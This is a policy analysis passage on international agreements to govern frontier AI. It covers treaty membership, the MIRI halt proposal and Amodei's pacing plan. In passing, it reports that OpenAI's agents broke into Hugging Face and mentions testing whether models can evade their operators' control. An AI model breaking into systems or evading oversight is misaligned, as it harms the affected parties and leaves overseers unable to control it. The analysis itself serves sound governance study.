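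Wide membership also makes an agreement more legitimate. People everywhere would suffer from an engineered pandemic, so they have a claim to a say in the rules. Wide membership helps with enforcement too. Inspectors tracing smuggled chips need foreign customs officers to cooperate, and governments that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to enforce it.

The number of members needed depends on the commitment. An incident channel needs only two countries. A compute ceiling needs every country that could host a very large cluster, and a ban on publishing dangerous models needs every country whose developers could build such models.

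### What would raise the number

As training takes less compute, more countries could build dangerous models. At the eight-month halving rate cited earlier, a country with a tenth of the compute behind today's best models could match them in 27 months, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years. Better chips would shorten both times. Two powers that reached an agreement would therefore have a few years to bring in others.

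Freely downloadable models shorten the wait much more, because a holdout that downloads a model doesn't have to train one. Raschka measured a lag of only about three months, and Barry's figure for hacking is six to seven months. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement that included China could stop most of the supply. The lag would then depend on the best publisher outside the agreement, which would probably be much further behind. Models already public would remain available to everyone.

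New chip producers would matter less if they depended on the same suppliers as existing ones. The Japanese company Rapidus, for example, plans to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027, but it uses Dutch printing machines. Rapidus would add one more country to the list of necessary members. A second maker of these machines would be a bigger change, because its customers could build chip factories that no current supplier could block.

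### Why broad agreements tend to ask little

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett studied environmental treaties that have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such a treaty can have many members only when it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it. When cooperation could achieve a great deal, only a few countries stay in.

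Suppose each of 100 identical countries can adopt a safety measure that uses 4.5 units of its own resources and gives every country, including itself, a benefit worth 1 unit. If all of them adopt it, each gains a net 95.5 units. But a country that adopts it alone loses 3.5, so without an agreement no country adopts it.

Five countries can sustain an agreement. Each gains 0.5 (a benefit of 5 minus a cost of 4.5), and if one leaves, the other four would lose by continuing, so they stop and the country that left gets nothing. A sixth member would leave, because it gains 1.5 by staying but would get 5 by leaving, since the other five would continue. The agreement therefore stops at five members and delivers about 5% of the possible gain. If the measure cost only 0.9, all 100 countries would adopt it even without a treaty.

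Barrett later showed that trade restrictions can change this result. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each side loses 0.1 for every partner it gives up. A country that joins k others gets 1 from its own measure and pays 4.5. It keeps its trade with the k members but loses its trade with the other 99 − k countries. Joining is better than staying out when

1 − 4.5 + 0.1k − 0.1(99 − k) > 0

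Countries all want to join once at least 68 others have, and prefer to stay out until then. The restrictions have turned a free-rider problem into an assurance game, and members can make it safer to sign early by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it.

Real countries aren't identical, which helps in the case of AI because a few chip suppliers can hurt an outsider more than dozens of ordinary trading partners can. An agreement could therefore reach its tipping point with far fewer members. But AI is harder in other ways. A country that stayed out of an AI treaty might end up with the world's strongest model, a bigger prize than the money saved by staying out of an ozone treaty. And if one reckless project could cause a catastrophe everywhere, restraint by 99 countries may do little good while the hundredth races, so the last holdouts could demand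 large concessions for joining.

### Trade limits, access and certification

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty with trade restrictions of this kind. Its members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Later they also banned imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and some other products containing the chemicals. A non-member could get an exemption by showing that it kept to the limits. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it.

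By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, but its trade rules were only one reason. China and India held out until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, and joined in 1991 and 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for the restricted chemicals, and American officials expected the United States to benefit from a phase-out even if it acted alone. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a frontier model.

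Members could offer chips, rented compute and AI models to countries that comply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped sales of advanced chips to most countries and offered larger quotas to governments that signed security agreements. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before most of its requirements took effect. The rule was meant to protect the American lead in AI and keep chips from China, but the same kind of quota could depend on whether a country accepts testing and inspections.

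Such offers work only if the holdout has no other supplier. At a July meeting summarised in Tanner and Kerry's article, officials and experts heard that several firms were turning to Chinese models because American ones were harder to get or more expensive. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to set the same conditions, or a country that one of them refused could buy from the other. Suppliers can also make exceptions to their own rules. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and exploded nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, yet in 2008 the main supplier countries, at Washington's urging, exempted it from their restrictions on civilian nuclear trade. Another large holdout might reasonably expect similar treatment.

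*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. The organisation would check whether a country's laws and regulator met minimum standards. Members would refuse imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

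In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration already rates foreign regulators. When it downgraded India's in January 2014, Indian airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until the rating recovered in April 2015. An organisation that audited AI regulators would need far fewer staff than one that audited every developer, and it might learn fewer company secrets.

The import ban is the weak part of the proposal. AI will soon contribute to the design or sale of most goods, and a customs officer can't tell by looking at a gearbox whether an uncertified model helped to design it. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar ban, on goods made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them, and concluded in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. Refusing to export chips to uncertified countries is much simpler. The organisation would also have to be willing to deny certification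 to the United States or China. And because the proposal covers only civilian AI, a certified country could still run a dangerous military project.

### What the initiatives of 2026 commit anyone to

Governments launched or proposed several wider efforts this year. None of them limits what a frontier developer may build.

| Initiative | Who is in | Who is out | What members have agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
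| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Nobody | Talk, and receive a yearly report |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | The United States and its main Western allies | Cooperate on access, technical standards and open-source AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | The United States and China | Nothing binding; they ask for mandatory tests and for states to explore a new institution |
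| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Share evaluations and warnings; developers also promise shutdown mechanisms |
| Secretary-General's framework | Nobody yet | Not settled | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Not settled | Nothing yet |

The UN dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States sent a working-level delegation, which emphasised adoption and economic growth. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a three-year term. The panel's chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. That makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves others to draft the rules.

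UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants governments to start that drafting, though he can't oblige them to. On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, he asked them to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

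China's organisation, WAICO, will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Iran, Vietnam and others followed two weeks later. The total had reached 38 by November, when China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states. Speakers at the July meeting thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear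 commitments. Even so, its work on technical standards could later extend to standards for tests.

The September call came from Finland and Norway. Its signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The call comes closer than the other texts to the conditions for a verified limit, but the two countries most likely to cross such a threshold didn't sign it.

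The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training. They only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and say the benefits of open release should be preserved. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone among the nine governments. An early report, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), counted six governments and ten companies, and noted that Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions although the United States didn't sign.

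Britain hopes to agree its Manchester Compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The planned guardrails are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Unlike the Paris signatories, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

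Some countries belong to more than one group. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the WAICO agreement and the September call, and has joined Pax Silica. Countries like it could introduce one group's tests or definitions to another. They could also choose whichever group has the least demanding requirements.

### The fear of being locked out

In consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants there also urged support for keeping frontier models under human control, so a country can want both access to AI and safety.

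Some governments fear that a ceiling on training compute would preserve the current leaders' advantage. Supporters can reply that it would constrain hardly any other country. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a country could still use 30 times the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3. This reply is good today but would be weaker if the ceiling fell as training became more efficient. Halving the ceiling every eight months would bring it down to DeepSeek-V3's level in a little over three years, just as more countries became able to reach that level. A fair schedule would probably have to let these countries train models that pass agreed tests.

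Access that depends on one foreign government is also insecure. Many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models after Washington held up the release of Claude Fable 5, according to Tanner and colleagues. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which a supplier would find harder to withdraw than an online account. (It would also find them harder to withdraw after a real breach.)

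Small countries may not be able to afford a regulator that could earn certification. Richer members could pay for one through a fund, as richer countries did for the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, but nobody has yet promised a fund on that scale. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, though this costs much less than such a fund would.

Open-weight models would be the hardest loss to replace, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying a developer or asking a foreign government. According to one view at the July meeting, China has helped other countries build capacity more by releasing such models than through diplomatic commitments. A ban on publishing dangerous models would therefore reduce China's influence as well as deprive poorer countries of a cheap supply. Members could offer hosted versions of the restricted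 models at a low price, but users would again depend on a foreign supplier and would have to send it their data.

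## Existing proposals tested against the conditions

Three published proposals reflect different judgments about what the United States and China could do together. The first is for talks, the second is for slower AI development, and the third is for halting it.

### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the two countries probably can't reach binding, enforceable agreements at the moment. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the dangers of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would then be domestic.

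Talks would still have two purposes. One is to make both countries' systems safer. Experts would share warnings of new threats and ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operators' control. Some tests could also help a developer build the ability being tested, so Sheehan would share only techniques that help safety much more than capability. A technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. If technical exchanges seem too risky, the two sides could discuss testing in more general terms. American officials could also learn from China, which has spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing, though Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy China's controls on speech.

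The other purpose is for each government to find out what its rival is doing about safety. A government that knows nothing about this will assume the worst, which gives it a reason to hurry. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. But discussions often make it clear whether officials have thought seriously about a risk, and that helps to predict what they might do. (It is weaker evidence of what they will do, since their superiors can overrule them.)

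This approach is compatible with all three games, even deadlock, because neither side gives anything up. For the same reason, it can't produce much restraint, and governments would still have little reason to take precautions that mainly protect foreigners. Talks could achieve more in an assurance game. In the worked example at L = 4, a government holds back if it sees at least a 32% chance that its rival will do the same, so talks that raised its estimate from 20% to 40% would lead it to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would not hold back even if it were certain that its rival would.

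Successful talks could make a later limit less likely, because safety methods that make racing less dangerous also give states less reason to avoid it. A binding agreement, which Sheehan treats as a bonus, may therefore not follow from the talks, but that is no reason to refuse them.

The other three conditions are easy to meet. The two sides need only a rough list of dangers that worry them both, and their official texts already overlap on loss of control. They could start at once, because they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI after the Beijing summit in May. Neither side makes a promise it could breach, and a government that found its rival neglecting a risk could complain, share less or leave.

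Sheehan would also leave the talks if Beijing offered safety measures only in return for chips, because a half-hearted concession won't make AI safe. This argument is convincing for testing, which works only if the testers want to find problems, but less convincing for a limit on training compute, which a government can obey without believing in it.

The approach can't stop a government from taking a dangerous step that it expects to benefit from. Sheehan accepts that the approach "might well prove insufficient" and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. A binding limit could take three years to negotiate, so somebody would have to be preparing one in the meantime.

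### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter mainly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026), so that development could be slowed if necessary.

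Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter and concluded in September that it was time to slow down. AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace among democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

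On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the details:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
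3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A significantly stronger model may not help improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. The government blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. A 90-day wait would cut the time it can use each model to help build the next one from 120 days to 30, though it could keep using older models.

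Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The proposal covers only significantly stronger models, so a company might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

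Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but, acting alone, has started with 14. It also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the 14-day wait as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Amodei's answer is that only a law can make every company comply, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

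Whether the United States could adopt such a law without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Among publicly available models the gap is about three months, and a two-month delay would use up most of that if Chinese developers kept their pace. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because slower American companies would leave them less to distil or steal. Amodei also wants tighter export controls to slow China's progress, and supports three bills for this purpose, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

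Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI. Amodei now calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These positions are consistent, since a company can want the means to pause without wanting to use them. Lifland disagrees with Amodei, arguing that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would last, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it safely could. In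 the worked example, this means accepting the worst outcome for a while in the hope that the rival responds.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing before long, but raises the more basic objection that nobody knows what it means in practice or how to enforce it. Amodei's waiting period is at least specific enough to debate.

### What it would take to bind China

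An American law wouldn't apply to a developer in Beijing. Amodei also intends the principles for other countries' laws, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), but the Chinese government would have to choose to adopt them. The two governments would have to add several things to make the wait mutual.

The two governments would first have to decide which models the proposal covers. If it applied only to models stronger than any other in the world, a Chinese developer three months behind would rarely have to wait. It would have to apply to any model above an agreed level that was much stronger than its developer's previous one. The governments would also need a shared test for "much stronger" and would have to keep replacing it as models improved.

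Compliance would be harder to check than compliance with a limit on training. Monitoring equipment may be able to detect whether chips are training a model or answering questions. But a new model is answering questions both when it writes code for its developer's researchers and when it serves customers, so inspectors would need to know which models the research teams were using and what for. Amodei regards evaluators inside companies as the key to verifying any pacing commitment, and they may well be within one country. But China and the United States are unlikely to give each other's evaluators an employee's access to their laboratories. Each country could use its own evaluators and let the other audit their records.

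An audit might find a violation only after the wait had ended, when the model had already done the forbidden work. Nobody could undo that work, so the penalty would have to affect what came next. For example, the other country could cancel its own next wait, or both could agree in advance that the violator's next wait would be twice as long. The rules would also have to cover government projects, since a wait that exempted military laboratories would leave out the projects that each side fears most.

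China also has to want the deal. The leading country would give up more in a mutual wait because it has the strongest model to withhold, so China might gain from one. But Amodei combines coordination with tighter export controls, and China may refuse to slow down alongside a country that is trying to widen its lead. The two governments could use a reversible concession of the kind discussed earlier, such as a promise not to tighten chip controls further during the wait.

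Their ideas of safety are close enough for this purpose. The plan mainly targets loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and China's AI safety framework warns that AI is starting to improve itself faster.

Companies can begin voluntarily, as Anthropic has. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already require some pacing with almost no preparation. But eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the leading developers had signed at the White House. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a bill would normally still need Trump's signature. A mutual wait would take longer because it needs the shared test and the audits. A binding American law would still help the talks, because Chinese state media have demanded proof that American rules bind American companies.

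### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", or regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September Sacks said that product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

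The main reply is that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes, so a small firm that adapts a model for hospitals would be exempt. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would be unlikely to ask for either. Amodei argues that liability, Sacks's alternative, is necessary but not enough by itself. That seems right for the worst risks, because a company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns.

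The reply is weaker for companies that are catching up, which would face the full cost of audits and evaluators just as they became serious competitors. The exemption also leaves a gap, because small models that anyone can download and alter may be dangerous too. Governments could reduce the risk of capture by choosing and paying the evaluators themselves. They would need to do this anyway before offering the rules to China, since Beijing is unlikely to trust a system designed by an American company that also campaigns for chip controls.

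### A halt led by the United States and China

The most ambitious of the three is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades, while letting them go on using today's AI. An executive council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit other powers.

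The limits on training are very low:

| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without either |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so no company could train another model that large. Scher and colleagues chose cautious figures because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. Governments could change the figures during negotiations or later.

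To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, bring them together in monitored facilities, and track new ones from the factory. They would use supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, checks on power use and short-notice inspections. Monitors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. The second ban might cover a method for training large models on many small, scattered computers. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

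Members would refuse to export AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that could use them to evade the limits. They would respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt a project to build superintelligence. Enforcement would work best against smaller states. Between the United States and China, it would amount to a threat of sabotage, with the same danger of escalation, though the agreement would at least define what was forbidden.

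The proposal depends on governments coming to see the danger as unacceptable. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that no government should accept such a risk. A government that agreed would be in an assurance game and would want to halt if others did too. In the LessWrong model described earlier, a 10% risk can be enough to create an assurance game. But Trump has compared warnings of this kind to hoaxes. Scher and colleagues also admit that the United States would lose its lead under the proposal, so the country that expects to win would have to give up the most.

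Safety here mainly means preventing loss of control. The drafters hope that governments worried about war, mass unemployment or misuse will support a halt for their own reasons. Some may, but a government that fears only misuse can test models before release, which costs far less than a halt.

The low ceiling makes checking harder. On the assumptions used earlier, 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days. So few chips would be far too hard for satellites to spot reliably, so inspectors would depend on finding and tracking the chips themselves. The ceiling would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, in five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the performance that takes about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP today. The research ban is supposed to prevent this, but it is the hardest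 part of the proposal to check.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would give other countries more reason to object than a higher one. A limit of 10^26 would leave most of them plenty of room, but at 10^24 none could train its own equivalent of DeepSeek-V3. Their participation matters because, by the proposal's estimate, others would catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The proposal is to offer holdouts security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions if that fails.

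The drafters don't expect the agreement to take effect soon. They say that "there does not yet exist the political will" for it, and offer a staged version that builds to the full halt. A register of chips could be ready within a year of a decision to create one, but a binding limit might take three years to negotiate, and some verification tools could take longer.

Proponents of a halt respond to the lack of political will by arguing that leaders may change their minds suddenly, for example after a disaster, and will then need an agreement already drafted. Earlier preparation did speed up the 1963 test ban and the convention that followed Chernobyl, but both required much less of governments. After Chernobyl, governments only had to promise to warn each other about nuclear accidents, whereas a halt would require them to give up a technology that earns money and that their armed forces want.

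### Whether to begin with modest steps

Sheehan warns against starting with unrealistically high goals, while Scher and colleagues warn that delay will make a halt harder to monitor as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. States can heed both warnings if officials exchange testing methods while engineers build a chip register and lawyers draft stronger limits. The register would help verify many kinds of compute limit, whatever ceiling governments chose.

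The proposals disagree more about how to use the time available. Two years of talks that produce no limit would do little harm if AI remains manageable, but if it doesn't, governments will have missed the period when compliance with a limit was easiest to check. Amodei's plan could recover some of that time, though Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days gains only a few months.

### The proposals compared

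The US-China incident channel is the only entry here that both governments have accepted.

| | What it assumes about competition | Meaning of safety it needs | How soon it could start | What happens after a breach | Weakest point | Supporters' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety in parallel | Rivals will do what protects themselves | A rough list of shared dangers | Now | There is no promise to break; either side can share less or leave | It can't stop a risky step that a government thinks will pay | It is a start, and the two countries can adapt |
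| Paced development | The US can slow down a little without losing its lead | Loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons | Voluntarily now; by law after Congress acts; with China later | A regulator blocks the model at home; nothing yet applies to China | It doesn't bind Chinese developers | Export controls and less copying would slow China too |
| Halt led by the US and China | Both would rather stop than risk extinction | Loss of control above all | A chip register within about a year of a decision; the full halt probably after several years | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Governments don't want it | A text should be ready if they change their minds |
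| Incident channel | Rivals can share warnings and keep racing | An agreed list of events to report | Agreed in September 2026, with details still unsettled | A missing warning costs trust | Neither side has said publicly which incidents count | It can prevent a misunderstanding without a treaty |
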